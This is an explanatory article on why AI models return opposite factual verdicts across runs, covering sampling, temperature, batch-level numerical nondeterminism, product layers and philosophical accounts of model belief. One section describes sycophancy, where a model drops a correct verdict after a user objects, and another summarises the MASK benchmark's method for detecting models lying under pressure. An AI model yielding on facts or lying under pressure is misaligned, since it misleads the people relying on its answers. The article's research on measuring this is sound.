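# Variance in AI models' factual verdicts: how to measure it, judge it and reduce it

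## Why the same question can get opposite answers

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now use these models to check whether a claim is true. The model usually gives a definite answer, but if it is asked the same question in a new conversation, it sometimes gives the opposite answer in the same confident tone. Several mechanisms can cause this, and some still operate when the user holds every available setting constant.

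The claim "The Danube flows through four national capitals" is true (Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade). Suppose an auditor asks a model ten times whether it is true, and six replies amount to "true" and four to "false". This invented result is enough to define the terms.

Each of the ten queries is a run, meaning a query made in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. A verdict is the model's answer reduced to true or false, or to "no verdict" when the model declines to choose. The verdict rate, p, is the share of runs on one claim, under stated conditions, that return "true". Here it is 0.6, but ten runs give only a rough estimate, and another ten could easily return "true" four or eight times. A flip is a pair of runs with opposite verdicts. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 24 of those pairs are flips.

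Noise is unwanted variation between verdicts that ought to be identical. Here it is occasion noise, which arises within a single judge, unlike level and pattern noise, which are differences between judges. Bias is the systematic part of error, which remains after averaging over runs. If we count "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the ten verdicts average 0.6 when the right answer is 1, so the example contains both noise and bias. If all ten runs had returned "false", there would be no noise and the whole error would be bias.

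That imaginary model would also be perfectly reliable. Reliability is how far repeated verdicts agree, and it does not imply accuracy. One simple measure is unanimity, the share of claims on which every run gives the same verdict, right or wrong. Reliability is easy to measure because an auditor doesn't need to know any correct answers, but it can be mistaken for accuracy. Whether a verdict rate of 0.6 also amounts to a degree of belief is a separate question.

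### From scores to a word

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To produce the next token, a model uses all the text so far, called the context, to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Separate software, called the decoder, picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the context. The computation then repeats on the longer text.

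*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a customer-support program has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. With the same scores, a random number of 0.5 falls in the first segment and the program looks up the customer's order, while 0.7 falls in the second and the program escalates the case to a human.

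Given the same text, weights and numerical conditions, the network computes the same scores. Randomness enters only when the decoder samples from those scores, and the "random" numbers it uses come from a deterministic algorithm. Someone who controls the whole system can restart that algorithm from the same seed and get the same text again, but a member of the public using a commercial model can't.

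In the simplest kind of fact-check, the model answers with a single token, "true" or "false". If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, repeated runs will give "true" about six times in ten. The decoder is working as designed whichever answer it gives, because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

### Temperature

A setting called temperature, written T, controls how much the draw matters. It divides every score before softmax, so that the probability of token i, with score zᵢ, becomes

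P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When only "true" and "false" are in play, and p is the probability of "true" at temperature 1, the formula reduces to

p(T) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If p = 0.60, a temperature of 0.5 makes the exponent 2 and the resulting probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. A temperature of 2 makes the exponent one half and the resulting probability 0.775 / (0.775 + 0.632), or about 0.55. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

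Lowering the temperature therefore pushes a one-token verdict further towards the side it already favors. A probability that starts at 0.40 falls to 0 by the same arithmetic. If the model favors the wrong side, an auditor using a low temperature will repeatedly get the same wrong verdict.

Two related settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and the top-p threshold is 0.5, "true" meets the threshold alone, so "false" can't be drawn.

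On many current models, the user cannot change these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. For an earlier model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a temperature of 1.0 or none. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings either, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off, according to a table that users compiled on the company's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. An audit of such a model has to measure the verdict rate at the provider's chosen settings.

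### One early word can settle the verdict

The worked numbers apply to a one-token verdict. Most leading models now first write a chain of reasoning that the user may never see. OpenAI says this hidden text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and users can't switch it off in its GPT-6.2 models. Each of those tokens comes from the same scoring and drawing procedure.

In the Danube example, a model that reasons before answering might list the capitals one by one. If the decoder draws "and Bucharest" after "Belgrade", the list has a fifth city, which is not on the river, and the verdict will almost certainly be "false". The probabilities for the last word alone would make the model look close to certain, because the uncertainty was all at an earlier word.

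Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, called such words forking tokens and looked for them in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Their simplest illustration asks who the British head of state is. Reasoning that starts by giving the current year as 2021 leads to Queen Elizabeth, while reasoning that starts with 2024 leads to King Charles. To find real cases, they started with one greedily decoded answer. At each token position, they tried every alternative to which the model gave at least a 5% probability, generated 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers.

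In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer among continuations up to the 34th token. At that token the reasoning gave the wrong name, Mia Sara, for an actress with a particular date of birth, and the continuations then converged on Mia Sara. An observer would have estimated the model's confidence at about 40% from the first token and about 100% from the last. Across seven tasks with 30 examples each, the share of examples with at least one such sudden change ranged from zero in a coin-flip puzzle to 63% in a letter-joining puzzle.

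*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, found that much of this apparent volatility was error from small samples. It used at least 200 continuations per position instead of 30, on two small open models. The distribution of final answers then stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and changed sharply at only a few points. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found a similar pattern at the level of sentences. With 100 continuations from each sentence, accuracy jumped or dropped at a handful of them.

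For many questions, the reasoning seems to have no point where the answer could go either way. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, after every sentence and made it answer immediately. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. They followed single chains of reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures whether a second run would have begun from the same answer. But the figures suggest that for most questions the model has its answer before it starts reasoning, and that for a minority the answer depends on the reasoning itself. If so, that minority is a good place to look for split verdicts.

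Reasoning also means that lowering the temperature does not always make the majority verdict more likely. Suppose a chain of reasoning can open in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely opening always leads to "false", and the other two always lead to "true". Ordinary sampling returns "true" in 60% of runs, but greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening and so always returns "false". This happened with the actress question, where greedy decoding produced the wrong name even though the right name had been the leading answer at the start.

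### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so identical questions should produce identical text. On a shared commercial service they often do not, because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model adds up very long lists of numbers at every stage, and the order of addition affects the last digits of its scores.

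The order of the additions varies because servers process many users' requests together, in batches, to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request is batched with different requests each time, so batch sizes vary. The low-level routines that run on the graphics chips, known as kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. This usually makes no visible difference. But when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and all the later text then follows from a different word.

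A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same outputs, but it looks erratic to an individual user, who controls only one request in the set. An older explanation is that a chip's thousands of processing units work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects this as the main cause, because multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on a graphics chip gives results that are identical to the last bit.

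To see how much this matters, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

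The company then replaced the kernels with versions that add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard.

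Two runs can differ in nearly every sentence and still return the same verdict. The eighty completions about Feynman, for example, first diverged where some had "Queens" and others had "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a fact-checker would have marked both versions correct.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how often models repeated the same text and how often they repeated the same answer. They ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. One task, which is close to true-or-false, is to decide whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten identical texts on 46% of these questions but gave ten identical answers on 99.6%. The figures for the open model Mixtral-8x7B were 50% and 84.8%. On college mathematics,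 GPT-4o never wrote the same text ten times, and its ten answers agreed on only half of the questions.

These models are old, so the measured levels are only of historical interest. Counting verdicts is still the better method, because counting distinct texts exaggerates the problem. Atil and colleagues also found less agreement when outputs were longer, perhaps because each extra token is another chance to diverge. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output did not vary.

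Like batch size, the type and number of graphics chips and the precision of the stored numbers affect rounding and change a model's output under greedy decoding, according to research reviewed in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some specialised parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) points out that other people's requests can affect which parts of such a model handle a given token. Software frameworks for serving models have begun to adopt kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, but users of a commercial service rarely know whether it uses them.

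Rounding may also affect runs at ordinary temperatures because it shifts the probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. For a one-token verdict, this effect is probably small compared with that of the random draw. If rounding moves the probability of "true" from 0.600 to 0.601, the verdict changes only when the random number falls between those two values.

### What a product adds

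So far the model has received the question in the same form each time, but in a finished product it often does not. Hydari and Iqbal list the layers that surround the model, including retrieval, memory, routing, model versions and live data. Any of these can change what the model receives, or which model receives it, even when the user types the same words.

Web search is the most obvious cause. A product that searches the web before answering adds the results to the model's context, and two runs a minute apart may retrieve different pages. The model then gets different input even though the user asked the same question. The facts can also change between runs. If an officeholder resigned this morning, yesterday's and today's verdicts on whether that person holds the office may be opposite and both correct, so the difference between them isn't noise.

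If a product has a memory feature that adds notes about a user to later conversations, two people who ask the same question send the model different contexts. An auditor who wants clean runs has to turn memory off or use an account with nothing stored in it. Asking the same question twice in one chat does not count as two runs, because the second answer can depend on the first exchange. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reuse even hidden reasoning from earlier turns when it is available.

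Requests that use the same model name may also be answered by different models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety filters that decline some requests, and developers can have those requests retried automatically on an older Claude model. A fact-check on a sensitive subject might therefore be answered by a different model than the previous fact-check was. Default settings also differ between models. Anthropic warns that a request with no stated level of reasoning effort runs at "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and at "high" on Claude Fable 5.2. The request succeeds either way, and the difference shows up only in cost, speed and results.

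Updates are the hardest cause to notice. In OpenAI's listing, the name "gpt-5.5" points to the snapshot of April 23, 2026. If a provider points such a name to a newer version, the verdicts change for everyone who uses it, even if their requests stay the same. The provider can also keep the same model but replace the hardware or software that runs it. Unlike sampling noise, this kind of variation appears as a sudden shift. The verdict rate on a claim might stay near 0.9 for weeks and then drop to around 0.3. Averaging runs from before and after the change would give a rate that neither version ever had. Recording the exact version and date of every run at least lets an auditor find the shift afterwards.

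### When the user objects

When a model changes its verdict after a user objects, it is responding to a different input, so the change is not a flip in the sense defined above. In a familiar case, the model returns "true", the user writes "I don't think that's right", and the model apologises and returns "false". The context for the second verdict contains the original question, the model's first answer and the user's doubt, all of which affect the probability of every new token.

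A model's tendency to give way to the user is usually called sycophancy. A model can be sycophantic even when its fresh runs all agree, and one whose fresh runs split evenly need not be. Sycophancy also behaves like bias, whereas the split in the Danube example behaves like noise. If objections push verdicts towards whatever the user seems to believe, averaging a hundred repeats of the exchange will not remove that push.

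In practice the two can mix. A model whose verdict rate on a claim is 0.6 might well change its answer sometimes when the user merely asks it to look at the question again, so a reversal after an objection does not prove that the objection caused it. The objection's effect can be measured by comparing two sets of conversations that are alike up to the user's second message, where the user objects in one set and neutrally asks for the answer again in the other. The effect is the difference between the two reversal rates. Both sets need many repetitions, even at temperature 0, because *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that small numerical differences compound from one turn to the next.

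## What a model believes when its answers differ

If an auditor asks a model the Danube question ten times and gets six "true" verdicts and four "false" ones, the auditor learns something about how the model answers. It is harder to say what the model believes about the Danube, or whether it believes anything. Researchers often conclude directly from repeated answers that the model is 60% confident, that it doesn't know, or that it knows the truth and said something else. Each conclusion assumes a different connection between answers and beliefs.

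If a model judges a claim true in six of ten runs and false in the other four, there are five main possibilities for what it believes. It may have no belief on the matter. It may have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6, matching its rate of "true" verdicts. It may believe the majority verdict, in which case the four "false" answers are slips. All ten answers may imperfectly reflect one hidden state inside the network. Or the model may form a new belief in each conversation as it reasons.

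### No belief at all

The simplest reading is that a model which answers both ways has no belief on the matter. One argument for this is that a large language model is, strictly speaking, a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, as Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Shanahan ties belief to behavior, and so finds the word more fitting as the system around the model becomes more sophisticated. The argument counts against saying that the bare network believes something about the Danube, but leaves open whether a finished product does.

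A stronger argument is based on the answers themselves. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, whatever the internal mechanism. Schwitzgebel would normally count conscious experiences among those reactions, but the paper sets consciousness aside by introducing "belief*", which requires only the right behavior. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer to a direct question, often relies on it when relevant, draws the obvious inferences from it, rarely denies it, and keeps to it unless new evidence turns up.

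A model that returns six "true" verdicts and four "false" ones fails the first condition. Similarly, when Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. One reply began with iron and ended with cobalt, the correct answer. Schwitzgebel concluded that the model probably had no belief* on this point, although models of that time were very stable on facts such as the capital of France. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the argument applies to any claim on which a model's answers still differ.

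*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* reports a related failure in tests on science, history, geography, biology and mathematics, where most models did not keep a stable picture of reality. Some recent models were steadier on key commitments but still gave way under pressure. This supports the no-belief reading less than different answers across fresh runs would, because a model that changes its answer when a user persists may still give the same first answer every time.

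*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the no-belief reading as a rule when measuring how often models lie. To identify lies, the researchers had to establish what each model believed. They first give the model a prompt that pressures it to make a false statement. They then ask a neutral question about the same claim three times and, if the claim is true-or-false, add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model identifies the position each reply takes. If these replies conflict, or the model lacks the knowledge, the benchmark records "no belief" and does not count what the model said under pressure as a lie. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

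This is a sensible precaution in a test for lying, since a model can hardly contradict a belief it doesn't hold, but it is a crude measure of belief. Suppose a model's verdict rate is 0.6 and its three direct answers are independent. All three will be "true" about 22% of the time (0.6³) and "false" about 6% of the time (0.4³). They will conflict the other 72% of the time. The test could therefore record the same model as believing the claim, disbelieving it or having no belief, depending on chance. The two indirect questions would make a consistent set of answers even rarer.

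The no-belief reading also loses information about how often a model gives each answer. A model that returns "true" in 95 runs out of 100 and a model that returns it in 50 are both inconsistent, but the first model's next answer is much easier to predict. Schwitzgebel accepts that people are inconsistent too, and recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. By that standard, the model with 95 "true" verdicts may well qualify.

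### A credence equal to the verdict rate

If belief comes in degrees, the verdict rate could measure it. A rate of 0.95 would mean near certainty, and a rate of 0.6 would mean a slight leaning towards "true". Researchers make this inference so often that Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, asked whether anything justifies it.

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model has some degree of confidence in a claim, they generally mean it literally. A credence in this sense is a real mental state, of the same kind as a person's confidence, that helps to cause the model's answers. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. Part of that evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance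 whether a statement the network is processing is true, so the network must hold some information about truth. But that information need not be a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street note that a probe would succeed equally well if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

They distinguish three ways in which researchers attribute credences, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

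- Stated confidence: the researcher asks the model how confident it is, and takes an answer of "75%" to be a credence of 0.75.
- Consistency over runs: the researcher asks who directed the film 100 times, and takes 95 answers of "David Fincher" to be a credence of about 0.95.
- Output probabilities: the researcher asks whether the claim is true or false, and reads off the probability that the network gives to the token "True".

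A model's stated confidence is a sampled output. A model that outputs 75% in one run might have output 60% or 90% in another, so no single report can simply be the model's credence. A researcher could ask many times and see where the reports cluster, but that would itself be a way of measuring consistency.

A model's consistency is an imperfect measure of its credence. A credence, if the model has one, should be a fact about the model and its weights, but the frequency of an answer depends partly on settings that the user chooses. Lowering the temperature or the top-p threshold usually makes the answers more uniform without changing the model's credence.

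Keeling and Street's suggested fix is to sample at the temperature that developers used in training, typically 1, and to set top-p to 1 so that it removes no tokens. The answers then follow the probabilities that the network learned. This removes distortions caused by the user's sampling settings, but perhaps not those caused by the developer's training. After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding the answers they prefer, which can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to how likely a claim is. Where the provider fixes the sampling settings, an outside auditor may also be unable to confirm that they match the recommended ones.

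Using a model's output probabilities would avoid sampling, but these are probabilities of tokens, while a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Researchers therefore need a "bridge principle" that converts token probabilities into credences. This is difficult, as an invented example shows. A model is given the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and assigns the following probabilities to the next token.

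| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure", "Absolutely" and other ways of saying yes | 0.04 |
| "No" and other ways of saying no | 0.30 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant words, such as "triangle" | 0.04 |

The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. It fails because "Sure" affirms the claim just as well. The additive principle sums the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which gives 0.54. But the same method gives the claim's negation 0.30, so the two credences add up to 0.84 when they should add up to 1. The normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the combined total for affirmative and negative tokens, which gives 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64.

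The normalised principle leaves out "Probably" as well as "triangle", although "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include it, because the model's confidence would then appear on two scales, the word's probability and its meaning. A model may also give different probabilities when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and neither wording is more correct than the other.

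An auditor who counts verdicts faces much the same choice. If ten runs return six "true" verdicts, two "false" ones and two refusals to choose, the verdict rate for "true" is 60%, but "true" accounts for 75% of the runs that gave a verdict. Reducing a reply of "probably true" to a verdict also drops the "probably".

Keeling and Street find no positive account of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. This is the deepest objection, and it would remain even if someone found the right settings and the right bridge principle. They leave open that someone may supply such an account, and urge caution until then. How often a person gives an answer, for example, need not match their confidence in it. Someone who is 60% sure that the Danube flows through four capitals, and who has to answer true or false, will say "true" every time because it is always the better guess. They would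 say "false" about four times in ten only if they answered at random in proportion to their confidence. A network that has learned to predict text might also give "true" a probability of 0.6 because about six in ten writers in its training data affirmed the claim, in which case the number would reflect the writers' views rather than the network's confidence.

### Between believing and not believing

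Long before chatbots, philosophers discussed people who sincerely say opposite things at different times. *In Between* (2001) introduced the term "in-between state of belief" for cases where it isn't quite accurate to say either that someone believes a proposition or that they don't. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when talking about a man. She would reject the rule if such a word came to mind, but usually none does. Another example is Geraldine, who sometimes admits that her teenage son smokes marijuana and at other times sincerely denies it.

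Schwitzgebel rejects the suggestion that these people have a credence of about 0.6. Someone with a credence of 0.6 feels unsure, as one might before an election, whereas Ellen and Geraldine feel confident in one situation and confident of the opposite in another. On Schwitzgebel's account, to have a belief is to match a cluster of typical dispositions closely enough, and they match only part of the cluster. Once we have described what each of them would say, feel and infer in which circumstances, there is no further fact about what she "really" believes. Critics have replied that degrees of belief can handle such cases.

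The model in the Danube example is much like Ellen. Its verdict depends on what comes up as it works out an answer, and it returns "false" when its list of capitals includes Bucharest. It also sounds equally sure both times, which fits Schwitzgebel's description better than it fits a credence of 0.6. But tone is weaker evidence in a model than in a person, because training shapes how a model phrases its answers and may make it sound confident whatever its internal state.

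### The majority verdict and how firmly it holds

The majority reading treats a model's most common verdict as its belief and a rarer verdict as a slip. Similarly, someone who answers "56" nine times and "54" once when asked for seven times eight believes the answer is 56 and misspoke once. Sampling gives this reading some support, because one unlucky token can lead a chain of reasoning to an answer the model would otherwise seldom give.

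The view that a model believes its majority verdict has a precedent in the Lockean thesis, which holds that a person believes whatever they consider sufficiently probable. If we treat the verdict rate as a probability and set the threshold at one half, the thesis gives us the majority verdict. But thresholds cause a well-known problem. Suppose a model returns "true" in 60% of runs on each of two claims, and the two verdicts vary independently. It affirms both claims in only 36% of runs, so by majority it believes each claim but does not believe that both are true.

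A 51% majority also counts as much as a 99% one, and even two equally large majorities may differ in how easily the model's answer would change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Its example is a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model has not ruled out an incompatible claim.

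They build on a proposal by the philosopher Leitgeb, who requires a belief to remain sufficiently probable when one assumes any other proposition that one doesn't disbelieve. Dies and colleagues turn this strict requirement into a score. For a believed claim P, the graded stability is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x runs over all the other statements in the test set that the model doesn't disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and P stays above the threshold for 176 of them, its stability is 0.88.

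Dies and colleagues get these probabilities from a model's internal representations of statements, not from its verdicts. They train a probe to sort the representations into true, false and neither, where "neither" stands for suspended belief. They then apply a second probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for definitions and 0.71 for medicines.

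For the median model in each case, a claim's probability on its own accounted for 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for definitions. The rest was not all random error, because after allowing for probability, the same claims still tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models. These correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, and some of the agreement may come from testing the models with the same statements and method.

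To check whether the stability score is related to behavior, Dies and colleagues paired claims that had similar probabilities but different stabilities. They asked each model for a true-or-false judgment and then challenged it three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its first answer changed more, on average, for the less stable claim in each pair. The individual estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The measure counts increases in support as well as decreases, so it doesn't show how often a model abandoned its answer.

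The absolute scores depend on the probe and the method of estimating conditional probabilities, so researchers using different tools can't expect to reproduce the 0.88. The more useful finding is that two claims with equal support can differ in how stable that support is. False beliefs can also be very stable, and Dies and colleagues warn against treating stability as a score to maximise.

### One hidden state behind all the answers

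A model's belief might be a hidden quantity that an auditor can infer from several kinds of answer, much as examiners infer a student's ability from many imperfect test questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. For each case, they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers and checked whether it predicted the others. If the answers had no common source, one number would not be enough to predict them.

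The cases came from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would have the higher average result. The model answered 16 prompts about each case at temperature 1.

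One prompt asked for a numerical probability and two asked for a likelihood in words or as a range. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of these formed matched sets of three. For example, the model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, asked whether to screen if a missed case was twice as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Anyone who maximised the expected result would switch from no to yes at the same credence in all three.

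Smolin and Wilder linked the hidden number z to each yes-or-no answer with the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z / (1 − z). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case, while z differs from case to case. They required β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Some such restriction is necessary, because a single number could in principle encode any behavior at all if the formula were flexible enough.

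Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on most of the cases and tested it on the 20% they had set aside. They inferred z from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. The weaker of the nine models did much worse. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a prompt style or domain left out of the fitting. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

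For the best models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers combined could provide. This softens Keeling and Street's objection to stated confidence. A single report can't be identical to the model's credence, because it depends partly on chance, but it can still be a good measurement of that credence. In weak models, the stated probability was a considerably worse summary.

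The formula also suggests how a model's credence could relate to how often it answers "yes", and the two are generally not equal. When α is 0 and β is 1, a credence of 0.6 produces "yes" in 60% of runs. With the same α and credence, the rate rises to 88% if β is 5 and 98% if β is 10. A verdict rate of 0.6 with a β of 10 therefore implies a credence of only 0.51. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to switching sharply from "no" to "yes" at a threshold, as a high β implies. If fact-checks work in the same way, a strong model with a verdict rate of 0.6 has a credence much closer to 0.5, and one with a credence of 0.6 may answer "yes" in nearly every run.

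Weak models often gave answers that seemed to contradict each other. For instance, many needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Yet their answers rose and fell with the same underlying credence, so a model that gives contradictory answers may still have a belief but convert it inconsistently into different kinds of answer.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. A more practical problem for an auditor of repeated verdicts is that the main test used one answer per prompt per case. Much of the hidden number's predictive success could come from telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, which it can do well without explaining why a model gives opposite verdicts on the same patient.

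Researchers who look for the hidden state inside the network must decide what would count as finding it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. There is also evidence that behavior which seems to require a fixed hidden state may have none behind it. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models played a game like twenty questions, in which they had to choose a secret target and answer yes or no to guesses. They struggled to keep the same target from turn to turn. This is harder than recalling a fact, though, because the model has to hold on to a choice it never wrote down, whereas training has already stored many facts in its weights.

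### A belief for each conversation

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's belief depends on the reasoning it happens to produce. They asked a model to reason about how likely something was, without asking for a number, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each case. After each piece, they asked for a probability and sampled five answers. With 30 cases per domain, this gave 750 stated probabilities per model and domain.

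They then calculated the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance within a case that comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning. It was typically around 0.5. If the 25 probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their variance would be 100. About 50 of that would come from differences between the five pieces of reasoning, and the other 50 from differences among answers that followed identical reasoning.

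In a second version, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each one. Answers generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case usually still predicted one another somewhat.

A model's weights make some conclusions more likely than others, and the reasoning in a given run moves the model towards one of them. "The model's belief" then refers to an average over possible conversations, which may not match any of them. If half of a model's conversations lead it to a probability of 0.9 and half to 0.3, the average is 0.6, but the model doesn't reach 0.6 in any conversation.

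Smolin and Wilder ran the branching test on only two models, the small open model Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and neither is close to the best systems of late 2026. They did not test the strongest models from their main experiment, which belong to the GPT-5.6 family, so the figure of one half may not apply to those models. They also deliberately chose uncertain cases. When Datta and colleagues interrupted the small Qwen model mid-reasoning on questions with a definite answer, it usually kept the same answer throughout, which suggests that reasoning may matter less for ordinary fact-checks.

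A model's belief can also change within a conversation after the reasoning has ended. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one series, and its probabilities drifted over the early answers. Someone with coherent beliefs should not expect their opinion to shift in a predictable direction just because they repeat themselves. This is another reason to start each run in a new conversation.

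Philosophers have also approached this question by asking what the believer is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. One is the model, meaning its architecture and weights. Another is the physical hardware, but different machines may handle successive messages in one conversation, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. A third is the "virtual instance", which is the model running in a single conversation, regardless of hardware. David Chalmers prefers the "thread", which continues even if the service switches models mid-conversation.

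Chalmers rejects the model as the believer partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. That objection seems weaker for factual claims than for personality or goals, since different conversations with one model have much in common in Smolin and Wilder's data. Another philosopher, Birch, doubts that any believer lasts even through a single conversation, since little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes internal information from earlier tokens to later ones. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such connections when it predicts the token after position 101. They defend the virtual instance as a strong candidate for the believer, along with two views that give a role to the persona, the character a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant.

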